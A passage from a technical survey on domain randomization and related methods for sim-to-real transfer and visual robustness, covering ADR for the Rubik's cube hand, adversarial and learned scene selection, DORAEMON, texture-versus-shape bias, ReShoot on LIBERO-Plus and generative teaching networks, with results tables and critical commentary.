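Here d is the number of properties, and highᵢ and lowᵢ are the ends of the range for property i. The entropy is the average logarithm of the widths, so doubling every width adds log 2, or about 0.69.

Light intensity is an example of how a single range develops. A value of 1.0 is normal brightness. The thresholds are the ones actually used for the vision network, but the step of 0.1 and the scores are illustrative.

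| Update | End tested | Images estimated closely enough | New range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upper, 1.0 | 82% | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| 2 | lower, 1.0 | 76% | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 3 | upper, 1.1 | 74% | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| 4 | upper, 1.2 | 55% | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| 5 | lower, 0.9 | 71% | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 6 | upper, 1.2 | 24% | 0.8 to 1.1 |
| 7 | upper, 1.1 | 78% | 0.8 to 1.2 |

At the same brightness of 1.2, the network scores 55% in the fourth update and 24% in the sixth. This can happen because ADR has widened other ranges in the meantime, so the bright light now comes with more unusual camera angles and colors. With more training, the network recovers and the brightness range grows again. The logarithm of the range's width is −1.61 after the second update and −0.92 after the last.

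The real steps were much smaller. For the policy, a step of 0.02 changed the size of the simulated Rubik's cube by about 0.3%. By the end of training, the size ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm around an average of 5.7 cm. Reaching each end of this one range took about 50 steps and, at 240 scores per step, at least 12,000 test episodes.

ADR doesn't check whether a property is irrelevant. If random hues made two faces of the cube look alike, the score at that end of the hue range would drop and the range would stop growing, which gives some protection against varying a property too much. But the developer still has to choose which properties to vary, and any property left out stays constant.

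### What ADR did for the vision network

For the vision network, ADR was only slightly better than ranges set by hand. On real images of the block, after about 13 hours of training each, the orientation error was 5.1 degrees with ADR and 5.2 with hand-set ranges, and the position error was 7.9 mm and 8.5 mm. On the Rubik's cube, after about 75 hours each, ADR lowered the orientation error from 7.8 to 7.5 degrees and the position error from 6.5 to 6.2 mm. The largest gain was in the angle of the cube's top face, where the error fell from 15.9 to 13.8 degrees.

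These gains are small compared with the effect of randomizing at all, since the network trained without variation misjudged the cube's orientation by 129 degrees. For appearance, ADR mainly saved the work of tuning.

### What ADR did for the policy

ADR made a much larger difference to the policy. The table shows the average number of targets reached in a row on the block task, with a maximum of 50. Akkaya and colleagues ran each policy 500 times in simulation, always with the manually set ranges, and 10 times on the real hand.

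| Ranges | Training time | Entropy | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 13.8 days | at most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR | 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR | 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR | 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longer and with more computing power | not given | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, widest ranges | not given | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first and fourth rows are the fairest comparison, because the two policies had the same training time and settings apart from the ranges. They performed about equally well in simulation, but on the real hand the ADR policy reached about five times as many targets. The other policy's ranges dated from before the hand was rebuilt, so the result doesn't show that ADR beats the best ranges a person could find. The gain that Handa and colleagues later got from widening their ranges automatically is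 further evidence that the approach helps.

In the last two rows, wider ranges came with more training, so either could explain the improvement. Starting with narrow ranges also speeds up learning. When the team trained policies from scratch with fixed ranges copied from ADR runs, those with wider ranges learned more slowly. The run in which ADR gradually widened the ranges learned faster than all of them.

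Wider variation also seems to teach the policy to infer more about the object it is holding. Akkaya and colleagues repeated the 2018 test, which used the policy's memory to tell large blocks from small ones. Their predictions were correct 68% of the time for the policy with the narrowest ADR ranges and 83% of the time for one with much wider ranges.

### The Rubik's cube

The harder task was to solve a Rubik's cube with the same hand. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the policy had to carry them out by turning the top face 90 degrees or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. In each test, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it with the same sequence of 43 steps (26 turns and 17 flips), which is as hard as solving it. Cameras tracked the cube's position and orientation. Sensors inside a modified cube measured the angles of its faces, except in the last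 row of the table.

| Ranges | Angles of the faces from | Average steps completed | Trials reaching half the sequence | Trials completing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand, 2 weeks of training | sensors | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, 2 weeks | sensors | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months | sensors | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months, widest ranges | sensors | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, months, widest ranges | cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

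Each policy had ten trials, so 20% is two completed sequences. A third trial ended after 42 steps, one short. The sequence was close to the worst case, because no cube needs more than 26 quarter turns and almost all need fewer. But the hand never completed it with cameras alone, even after the team cut a corner off each center sticker so that the cameras could detect which way a face had turned.

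At equal training time, ADR roughly doubled the number of steps completed, but neither policy came close to finishing half the sequence. The successful policies had trained for months, accumulating about 13,000 simulated years of practice, while the team kept improving the simulator and the network. The cube results therefore show what ADR made possible with a very large amount of training, but the block results are better evidence that ADR caused the improvement.

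### Choosing the hardest cases

ADR draws values evenly within each range, so a network may spend much of its training on images it already handles well. Adversarial methods instead look for the variation on which the network does worst. A second program chooses the distribution p of scenes to make the loss as large as possible, while the network h trains to make it small:

min over h, max over p, of E[ loss(h(x), y) ]

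where x is an image drawn from p and y is its label.

In the earlier example of cows and camels, suppose the adversary can choose the background in each image. If the classifier puts any weight v on the background, the adversary always shows the background that pushes the prediction toward the wrong animal, and the average squared error becomes (1 − u + |v|)² + u², where u is the weight on shape. This is smallest at v = 0 and u = 0.5, so the best classifier ignores the background, as it does under full randomization. In practice the classifier and the adversary train in turns, and the classifier may for a while learn the reversed link between background and animal instead.

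Khirodkar, Yoo and Kitani (2018), in *VADRA*, used reinforcement learning to choose where to place cars and other objects in simulated surveillance scenes. The program learned to put objects far from the camera or partly outside the picture, where they are harder to detect. On real footage from one camera, a car detector trained on 5,000 such images reached an average precision of 94.7, compared with 88.1 for random placement. With 10,000 images, random placement did better (97.6 against 96.4), so choosing hard cases reduced the number of images needed but did not raise the best accuracy. The method needs no real images, although the simulator copied the layout of the filmed place.

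The method can also use unlabeled real photographs, by rewarding images that resemble them. In a test with 12 kinds of object, the adversary alone raised accuracy only from 25.5% to 27.1%. Adapting the classifier to unlabeled photographs raised it from 25.5% to 47.6%, and adding the adversary brought it to 50.5%. The adversary controlled only how often each kind of object appeared, which may be why it helped so little.

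Zakharov, Kehl and Ilic (2019), in *DeceptionNet*, applied the same objective to images that had already been rendered. A second network changes the background, adds slight noise, bends the picture or relights the object, and learns to increase the first network's error. The method also needs no real images. They trained the first network on handwritten digits on a plain black background and tested it on digits pasted over patches of color photographs. Accuracy was 56.6% without changes, 83.1% with random changes of the same kinds, and 90.4% when the second network chose them. For small pictures of 11 household objects, the figures were 42.9%, 53.1% and 95.8%.

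They also compared DeceptionNet with PixelDA, a domain adaptation method that trains on unlabeled real images from the test setting. PixelDA did better in that setting, scoring 95.9% on the digits and 99.9% on the objects. On new test sets that resembled the old ones, it fell to 72.5% and 76.0%, while DeceptionNet scored 89.4% and 99.0%. The new object set had only three objects, which made high scores easier to reach for both methods.

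An adversary needs limits, because the easiest way to make a network fail is to erase the object. Zakharov and colleagues therefore set bounds by hand, for example keeping the color of a digit different from its background. An adversary that controls a simulator can also create tasks that nobody could solve. The regret rule of Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025), described earlier, avoids this because regret is zero on an impossible task, where the agent already gets the best achievable reward.

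Random disturbances can also work better than a trained adversary. Akkaya and colleagues trained a network to push on the cube and interfere with the hand's commands, to imitate effects that the simulator left out. Policies transferred better to a different set of simulations when they were trained against networks with random weights, redrawn for every episode. The team attributes this to the greater diversity of the random networks, even though each was a weaker opponent.

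### Choosing what scores best on real images

If labeled real images are available, a developer can choose the variation that leads to the best accuracy on them. Ruiz, Schulter and Chandraker (2018), in *Learning to Simulate*, write this as two nested problems. Let ψ be the simulator's settings, such as the probability of each type of car, and let θ*(ψ) be the weights of a network trained on images made with those settings. The best settings are

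ψ* = the ψ with the smallest loss of θ*(ψ) on the real validation images

It is hard to differentiate through a renderer and a whole training run, so one approach uses REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method. It draws several settings, trains a network for each, and shifts the average setting toward those whose networks scored above the recent average.

They tested the method on marking the pixels that belong to cars in real KITTI street scenes. The score is the overlap between the marked and true pixels, divided by the total area they cover. A network trained with learned settings scored 0.579, one trained with random settings scored 0.480, and one trained on 982 labeled real images scored 0.778. A developer who already has that many labeled images may therefore do better to train on them.

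The method can also keep a spurious correlation. If the validation photographs show cows on grass, the settings with the best score will put cows on grass. The cow classifier that relied on the background scored higher on such photographs than the randomized one. The validation images have to include the conditions that might change, or the search will select settings with too little variation.

Every step of this search means rendering and training again, so its cost matters. Behl, Baydin and colleagues (2020), in *AutoSimulate*, compared REINFORCE with random search and with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to pick the next settings. They also developed a faster method, AutoSimulate, which estimates how the trained weights would shift if the settings changed slightly. Its starting point is one step of Newton's method,

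change in weights ≈ −H⁻¹·g

where g is the gradient of the training loss on the new images and H is the matrix of second derivatives. It then follows the effect of that shift on the validation loss, without retraining from scratch.

They used the photorealistic renderer of Hodaň and colleagues and searched over 54 settings that controlled how many images came from each place in three rooms at each of two quality levels. The table gives each detector's mAP@50 on real photographs, along with the number of images and the time needed to reach the best validation score.

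| Search method | mAP@50 | Images rendered | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 37.2 | 86,150 | 31.8 |
| Random search | 37.0 | 34,300 | 37.3 |
| Bayesian optimization | 37.5 | 9,200 | 23.1 |
| AutoSimulate, fastest version | 37.4 | 2,950 | 0.6 |
| AutoSimulate, most accurate version | 45.9 | 17,850 | 8.5 |

Behl and colleagues conclude that random search and Bayesian optimization outperform REINFORCE. Their results support this only for the number of images needed, since accuracy was almost the same for all three. With a smaller detector, REINFORCE was the most accurate at 24.7, compared with 20.6 for random search and 19.5 for Bayesian optimization. Ruiz and colleagues had earlier found random search less accurate than REINFORCE. It scored 0.407 on the KITTI cars, below even random settings. Behl and colleagues had to write their own version of REINFORCE because the original code wasn't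 public, so differences between the two versions may explain part of the disagreement. A developer has little reason to start with REINFORCE when Bayesian optimization is freely available and needed about a ninth as many images.

The gain of the most accurate version of AutoSimulate is also hard to explain, because that version drops the second derivatives altogether, while the version that follows the derivation most closely scored only 36.1.

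In *Task2Sim*, Mishra, Panda and colleagues (2021) trained one model to choose different settings for each task. They pretrained a network for other image-recognition tasks on rendered pictures of single objects, and could turn eight kinds of variation on or off, such as light color, blur, materials and background. Their model takes a numerical description of a task, computed from some real examples, and predicts which kinds of variation to turn on. They trained it with REINFORCE, using accuracy on 12 real tasks as the reward, and it can then choose settings for a new task without another search.

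The switches are needed because more variation can lower accuracy. In a first experiment, adding random backgrounds to images that already varied in object pose, lighting, blur and materials lowered accuracy on all four tasks, including from 44.8% to 29.9% on house numbers and from 30.8% to 14.6% on sketches. Before that, adding random materials had raised accuracy on house numbers from 35.6% to 44.8% but lowered it on sketches from 35.5% to 30.8%. Each version used 100,000 images, so part of the loss may come from spreading the same number of images over more kinds of variation. On average over the 12 tasks, the chosen settings did better than switching everything on and came close to pretraining on an equal number of ImageNet photographs.

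### Keeping success above a floor

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, state the aim of ADR as a single optimization problem. Let p be the distribution of simulator settings. Their method, DORAEMON, looks for

the p with the highest entropy, subject to P(success under p) ≥ α

With the success threshold α set to 0.5, the variation grows as long as the policy succeeds at least half the time. The developer has to define success, for instance as pushing a box to within 3 cm of a goal, but the method needs no real data.

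The minimum success rate, α, matters because some settings are impossible. In one example, a cart has to hold its position on a slope, and if the slope is too steep, its motor can't overcome gravity. With α at 0.5, the range of slopes grows until about half of them are too hard. A higher α keeps the range narrower. In tests, the policies learned to handle every solvable slope with every value of α tried.

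DORAEMON also uses its data more economically than ADR. An edge test in ADR gives information about only one end of one range. DORAEMON estimates the success rate of a new distribution from the K episodes the policy has just trained on, by giving more weight to settings that would become more common:

estimated success = (1/K) · Σ [ p_new(ξₖ) / p_old(ξₖ) ] · sₖ

Here ξₖ is the setting in episode k, and sₖ is 1 if the episode succeeded and 0 otherwise. If the new distribution draws heavy boxes twice as often, each episode with a heavy box counts double. The estimate becomes unreliable when the two distributions are very different, so the method limits how far each update can move the distribution. If success falls below the floor, the method moves to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success.

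Tiboni and colleagues compared the rules on a robot arm pushing a box with an unknown center of mass. They varied 17 physical properties, including the box's weight and the friction in the joints. The table gives success rates over 10,000 simulated attempts, which covered the full range of settings, and over 30 real-world attempts.

| Rule for the ranges | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No variation | 15.1% | 13.3% |
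| Full range from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| LSDR, which moves toward a target range set in advance | 37.8% | 46.7% |
| ADR | 30.5% | 26.7% |
| DORAEMON | 66.6% | 60.0% |

Training on the full range from the start was worse than no variation, because none of the ten policies trained that way learned to do anything useful. DORAEMON succeeded in 18 of the 30 real attempts and ADR in 8, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. LSDR succeeded in 14, which is too close to DORAEMON's 18 to rank the two. Tiboni and colleagues attribute ADR's result to its ranges growing too slowly to become wide enough by the end of training. That would matter less with the budget OpenAI had for the Rubik's cube.

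In two of six simulated tasks, DORAEMON's performance declined late in training, probably because the policy was getting too many very hard or impossible settings. The team dealt with this by keeping the best policy from the whole run. The experiments varied only physics, so they don't show whether DORAEMON would beat ADR at varying colors and lights, where ADR had gained little over hand-set ranges.

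Developers still set ranges by hand in 2026, as in the robot-arm study that compared five features. ADR and DORAEMON need regular scores from the simulator. Reinforcement learning produces these scores anyway, but training a model to imitate recorded demonstrations, as in the robot-arm study, would have to pause for simulated tests and then continue with new demonstrations for the wider ranges.

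## Varying real photographs and recordings without a simulator

The search methods just described need a simulator that can render new images, but many datasets consist of photographs or videos, which can't be re-rendered. A simulator stores a cow and a meadow as separate objects, so a program can draw the same cow anywhere. A photograph is a single grid of pixels that doesn't mark where the cow ends, and light reflected from the grass may have tinted the cow's belly.

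To vary the background, a developer has to separate the object from its surroundings or redraw the picture, and either step can damage the image of the object. The options range from changing all the pixels at once, which takes little compute, to redrawing a whole video with a generative model.

### Changing colors and crops

The easiest option is ordinary data augmentation, which needs no information about what a picture shows. Even simple crops and color changes affect which features a network uses, and they sometimes make it rely more on irrelevant ones.

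Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, devised a way to measure this using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A network's shape bias is the share of its answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the surface. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used this test on ResNet-50, a standard image network, after training it on ImageNet with different image changes.

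ImageNet training usually includes random crops that may keep as little as 8% of a picture. A network trained with these crops had a shape bias of 19.5%, compared with 28.4% for one trained only on the central part of each picture. Hermann and colleagues suggest that a random crop often cuts off part of an object's outline, which makes shape a less reliable cue than texture. Most developers still use random crops because they raise accuracy on ordinary photographs from 70.7% to 76.6%.

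Changing the colors raised the shape bias to 25.8%, and adding noise raised it to 30.7%. The researchers then combined color changes, blur, noise and larger crops, applied them more often and trained for longer, which raised the shape bias to 62.2%. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the same kinds of object rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. The cow classifier similarly lost accuracy when it could no longer use the background as a cue.

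Changing colors can remove information the network needs when color matters to the task, as when a red goal turns green. Color changes also treat an object and its background alike. Shifting the colors of cow photographs can turn the grass bluish, but if grass appeared only behind cows in the training data, it still does. The network may stop relying on green but can still use the blades of grass to recognize cows.

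### Cutting objects out and pasting them elsewhere

Breaking the link between cows and grass takes a mask, a map with the value 1 for each pixel of the object and 0 for the rest. The new picture is then

new image = mask · photograph + (1 − mask) · new background

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, varied training videos for robots. In simulated videos, where exact masks were available, they used the masks to replace the textures of tables, floors and walls with others from a pool of 859. An image generator had made many of these from descriptions of kitchens, laboratories and factories. In real recordings they instead changed whole frames, for example by cropping, recoloring or blurring them.

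Errors in the mask can bring the spurious correlation back. If the mask is slightly too wide, every cow keeps a thin rim of grass, and the network can infer the original background from it. If the mask is too tight, it may cut off relevant features such as ears or legs. Pasting also adds a new feature, the seam around the object. A detector trained on pasted targets can learn to detect the seams instead of the targets, and it will then fail on real photographs, which have none.

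The logic of domain randomization suggests a remedy, which is to make the seam uninformative. A developer can vary it by pasting with sharp, blurred and blended edges, and can paste distractors in the same way so that a seam no longer marks the target. Pasted objects also keep the light of their old surroundings and cast no shadow on the new ones. And random placement discards useful context, as it did with the floating cars. (Cutting and pasting can also make test images, as in ImageNet-9, a collection that swaps the backgrounds of photographs.)

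### Style transfer and Stylized-ImageNet

Style transfer repaints a picture in the manner of another one and needs no mask. An image network turns a picture into feature maps, each of which records how strongly one visual pattern appears at each place. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of a map describe the style fairly well, while the positions of its high and low values describe the layout. The method that Geirhos and colleagues used keeps the layout and replaces the two statistics with those of a painting:

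new map = σ(painting) · (map − μ) / σ + μ(painting)

A second network turns the new maps back into a picture. Geirhos and colleagues applied this to all of ImageNet, choosing a painting at random for each photograph from a collection of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. A lemur in one of these pictures keeps its outline, but brushstrokes unrelated to the animal replace the texture of its fur.

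To check that local texture had become uninformative, they trained a network that uses only 9 × 9 pixel patches. Its top five predictions included the right answer for 70.0% of the pictures in ordinary ImageNet and 10.0% in Stylized-ImageNet.

They then measured the shape bias of people and of ResNet-50. People chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The network chose it 22% of the time after ordinary training and 81% of the time after training on Stylized-ImageNet. The table shows how accuracy changed, and its last column gives the mAP@50 of an object detector built on each network.

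| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet | Object detection |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then fine-tuning on ImageNet | 76.7% | 75.1 |

Training on stylized pictures alone lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 16 points. The paper's full title says that more shape bias improves accuracy, but for classification the evidence is the 0.6-point gain in the last row, and that network had also trained for longer. The gain in object detection is larger. Training on both stylized and ordinary pictures also reduced errors on pictures with noise, fog, snow and other damage absent from training, from 76.7 to 69.3 on a standard scale.

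Style transfer is harmful when texture is relevant. For example, many of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds with similar shapes, and telling them apart requires looking at the coat.

### What later work found about shape and texture

*Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods* (Brochu, 2019) repeated the approach on four image collections and added a training rule meant to increase the shape bias further. The networks became more robust and relied more on shape, but their accuracy did not improve.

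Geirhos and colleagues had credited the robustness to the use of shape. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by training networks on edge maps, which are line drawings that a program extracts from photographs and that contain no texture. They used 20 ImageNet classes and also trained every network on ordinary photographs. The table shows how many of 100 conflicting pictures each network classified by shape, and its accuracy on damaged photographs.

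| Additional training images | Classified by shape | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps relied more on shape than the one trained on stylized photographs, but was less robust than the network trained without additional images. The most robust network relied fairly little on shape. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that the shape bias is a by-product. Styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings.

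The claim that networks prefer texture has also weakened. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the false texture in the conflicting pictures covered the background as well as the object, which strengthened the texture signal. People had answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them toward shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture, but only 28% after they cut each picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small shapes such as an eye or a wheel. People kept 76% on the shuffled pictures, and a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62%.

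They also found that networks for medical images depend most on color, and that networks for satellite and aerial images depend more on texture than those for everyday photographs. A developer in either field who randomizes color or texture because it helped on ImageNet may remove information the network needs.

### Redrawing recorded robot demonstrations

Robot recordings are harder to vary than photographs, because each frame comes with the action the robot took at that moment. Earlier methods changed one frame at a time with masks, for instance by painting in new objects or by filming in front of a green screen and replacing it. Others generated entirely new videos and then estimated which actions would have produced them. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ReShoot*, point out that edits to single frames don't carry over to the rest of the recording or to a second camera, and that estimated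 actions are less certain than recorded ones. Their method, published in September 2026, redraws the whole recording and keeps its actions:

1. A model that handles both images and text describes the recorded scene. It then rewrites the description with one change, to the background, an object's color or shape, the surface material or the robot's appearance, or by adding a stationary object.
2. A program extracts an edge map from every frame of the two videos, one from a fixed camera and one from a camera on the robot's wrist.
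3. A video generator redraws each video so that it fits the new description and follows the edges. Both videos use the same description and the same random starting point, which encourages them to match.
4. Another network sharpens the result, because blur would make the generated half of the training data look different from the recorded half.
5. The language model rewrites the instruction, so that "black bowl" becomes "red metal bowl" if the bowl has changed.
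6. The program copies the recorded actions and joint positions into the new episode without changing them.

Frame 50 of the new video must still show the moment of action 50. The generator accepts only certain video lengths, so the program repeats the last frame until the length fits and cuts off the extra frames afterwards.

The generator receives only edges and a description, so it changes far more than the one feature named. Pixels in the fixed camera's video differed from the originals by an average of 81 on a scale from 0 to 255. The edges survived reasonably well, with a correlation between old and new edge maps of 0.80 for the fixed camera and 0.70 for the wrist camera. Both values are below the 0.96 correlation between neighboring recorded frames, so some outlines did move.

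Generated objects can therefore drift away from where the gripper closes. The method can only change an object's shape within its old outline. The rewritten instruction is based on the description, not the finished video, so it is wrong if the description includes the word "red" but the generated object isn't red. Kim, Choi and colleagues didn't filter out failures, and in 20.5% of the episodes the rewritten description contained no change.

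### ReShoot on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark

The main test was LIBERO-Plus (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which builds on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its 10,030 tasks vary the fixed camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, the image noise and the layout of the objects. OpenVLA-OFT, the model used in the robot-arm study of five features, succeeds in 97.1% of the original tasks but only 69.6% of the varied ones. Its success rate is 93.3% with new backgrounds, but only 56.4% with a moved camera and 31.9% with a new starting pose.

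Kim, Choi and colleagues trained three versions of OpenVLA-OFT for 150,000 steps each. One version used 1,693 recorded episodes, another used 1,000 redrawn ones, and the third used both, sampled so that on average half of each batch came from each source. The recorded episodes provide images like those in the test, while the redrawn ones add variety. The table gives success rates on 2,000 LIBERO trials and on a sample of 2,395 LIBERO-Plus tasks. The LIBERO-Plus results are also split into LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

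| Training data | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus sample | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 96.9% | 82.3% | 91.6% | 87.0% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Half recorded, half redrawn | 96.5% | 85.5% | 92.8% | 86.8% | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| Redrawn only | 77.0% | 64.3% | 74.6% | 65.7% | 72.2% | 44.7% |

The mixture barely lowered scores on the original tasks and raised them by 3.2 points on the varied ones. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test episodes, though the statistical test doesn't account for differences between training runs.

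Success rose by 22.5 points when the camera had moved and by 12.1 points with noisy images, although ReShoot deliberately changes neither. It rose by 7 points with changed background textures, which made up about a third of the sample and so account for roughly 2.3 points of the 3.2-point overall gain. Success didn't improve with changed lighting. It fell most with reworded instructions, which Kim, Choi and colleagues attribute to the rewritten training instructions. They attribute the unexpected gains with moved cameras and noisy images to the general variety of the redrawn images. The slight movement of the outlines may also have acted like small camera shifts, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

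Training only on redrawn episodes worked much worse, partly because the generated images only resemble the simulator's and partly because the instructions in 26% to 48% of these episodes no longer had the benchmark's wording. But it worked better than training only on recorded episodes when the camera had moved.

All three versions also used the model's usual simple image changes. Kim, Choi and colleagues did not compare ReShoot with stronger changes, arguing that color shifts vary images much more narrowly. Their argument holds for bowls that change from black to red, but simply adding noise might also produce much of the gain on noisy images.

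They also tested the method on two real robots, where it made a clearer difference. For one robot, they took 43 recorded demonstrations with a red cube and made a copy of each, with the cube redrawn in blue and the instruction changed to match. When both cubes were on the table and the instruction named the blue one, the policy trained only on the recordings succeeded in 0 of 21 trials, and the policy also trained on the redrawn copies succeeded in 9. With only the red cube on the table, the policies succeeded in 14 and 10 of 20 trials, respectively. The redrawn copies may have worsened performance on the original task, but 20 trials are too few to tell.

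The other robot had 100 demonstrations of four tasks, all with black objects, and the team redrew each one seven times in other colors. Success with recolored objects rose from 0 to 19 of 40 trials, while success with black objects stayed about the same (21 and 23 of 40). Many of the test colors also appeared in the redrawn videos, so the result shows that generated colors can stand in for real ones but doesn't show that the policy handles any color.

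### Changing the training objective

A policy trained on varied images may still represent the same scene differently for each background, as Slaoui and colleagues found with cart-pole. Two recent methods directly penalize these differences.

Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, use pictures of motionless scenes, which are cheap because they need no recorded actions and no simulated physics. The pictures show the same scene from several camera positions, in different light or with different clutter. Let f be the network's internal description of a picture. For two pictures o₁ and o₂ of the same state, training adds the penalty

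‖f(o₁) − f(o₂)‖²

and for pictures of different states it adds

max(0, 0.5 − ‖f(o₁) − f(o₂)‖²)

The first term makes descriptions of the same state more similar. The second makes descriptions of different states less similar, because otherwise the network could satisfy the first by giving every state the same description. The network also learns to estimate how the camera moved between pictures and where the important objects are, so that its descriptions retain information about the scene. The policy learns at the same time, from 200 recorded demonstrations per task.

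On real robots, Yang and colleagues report success rates about 40% higher on average than with ordinary imitation when the camera, lighting or clutter changed. Their method also did 18% better than adding images from generative models, which could rotate the viewpoint by up to about 30 degrees but failed beyond that. This comparison changes both the images and the objective, so it can't separate their effects. A cleaner comparison gave ordinary imitation and the new objective the same additional robot recordings. With a moved camera, ordinary imitation succeeded about 20% and 30% of the time on two tasks, while the new objective succeeded 60% and 70% of the time. Each figure comes from only about 20 trials, but the gaps are large.

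Kim, Kim and colleagues go further and make the policy predict the near future in a form that leaves out appearance. They first train two video encoders. The task encoder learns to describe a clip the same way under two different changes of appearance, while the domain encoder learns to describe different clips the same way if they share the same change. A penalty discourages overlap between the two descriptions. While learning to act, the policy must also predict the task encoder's description of the next few frames, and a similar penalty keeps appearance out of the policy's description of the present. The encoders are not needed after training.

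A test of the new objective used a deliberate spurious correlation. During training, the camera always showed five LIBERO tasks from the left and five others from the right, and the test swapped the sides. An ordinary policy never completed the task it was told to do, and 73% of the time it instead did one of the tasks that training had shown from the side it saw. With the new objective, the policy completed the right task 58% of the time and made that mistake 5% of the time. An ordinary policy that had also trained on the same varied videos completed the right task only 2% of the time. Those videos came from other datasets, and the LIBERO demonstrations kept their link between task and camera, so this result isn't evidence against randomization.

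Kim, Kim and colleagues tested their policy on LIBERO-Plus. Averaged over changes in camera, lighting, background and noise, it succeeded 69.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the same network trained on the same varied videos with the ordinary objective, and 57.7% for OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA-OFT did better with new backgrounds (93.6% against 70.0%) but far worse with a moved camera (10.4% against 68.4%). Over all seven kinds of change, OpenVLA-OFT was ahead by 55.8% to 50.8%, mainly because the new policy almost always failed when the instruction was reworded.

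Kim, Kim and colleagues' 69.1% is not comparable to ReShoot's 85.5% because they gave every policy only the fixed camera, whereas ReShoot's policies also had the wrist camera, which LIBERO-Plus does not move. In tests by Fei and colleagues, removing the wrist camera lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score with a moved camera from 56.4% to 10.4%. ReShoot's sample also contained many of the background changes that OpenVLA-OFT handles well, which is why its recorded-only policy scored 82.3% rather than close to 69.6%. Yang and colleagues did not use LIBERO-Plus.

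Other recent scores need the same care. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8%, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reported 80.0% on all 10,030 tasks for a model without additional training. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) used a 15% sample.

When a simulator of the task exists, varying its scenes directly still works well. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations with the same kinds of variation as their benchmark. Its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The training and test scenes came from the same generator, so this test was easier than a real room would be. The policy still succeeded only 30.3% of the time with a new starting pose.

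## Training a network to generate the training data

The methods so far all change an existing simulated scene or recorded image, and a person decides what may change. In *Generative Teaching Networks*, Such, Rawal and colleagues (2019) instead trained a neural network to turn random numbers into training images, without anyone listing the features to vary. They judged it only by how well other networks learned from those images. Most of the images looked strange, and one explanation they considered is that the network had learned to do something like domain randomization.

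Unlike most renderers, a neural network is easy to differentiate, and the gradient shows how to change each image so that the next network learns more from it.

### How the generator learns

A generative teaching network (GTN) is a generator that makes training data for untrained networks, called learners. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the training works as follows.

1. Create a learner with a randomly chosen architecture (the number and size of its layers) and random weights.
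2. Feed the generator 128 random numbers and a label, such as "7". It outputs an image. Repeat this until there is a batch of 128 images.
3. Train the learner on the batch for one step of gradient descent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the learner has taken 32 steps and seen 4,096 generated images.
5. Show the learner real training images and measure its loss on them.
6. Compute how that loss would change if the generator's weights changed slightly, and adjust them to lower it.
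7. Discard the learner and start again with a new one.

Steps 2 to 4 are the inner loop, and the whole procedure is the outer loop. The learner never trains on real images. They affect only the generator, through the loss in step 5, called the outer loss.

The gradient in step 6 is a meta-gradient, meaning that it passes through a whole training run. Let φ be the generator's weights and θₜ the learner's weights after t steps. Leaving out momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, each inner step is

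θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α · (gradient of the loss on batch t)

where α is the learning rate. The images in batch t depend on φ, so the final weights θ₃₂ do too, and the chain rule gives

dL/dφ = Σₜ (∂L/∂θ₃₂) · (∂θ₃₂/∂θₜ₊₁) · (∂θₜ₊₁/∂φ)

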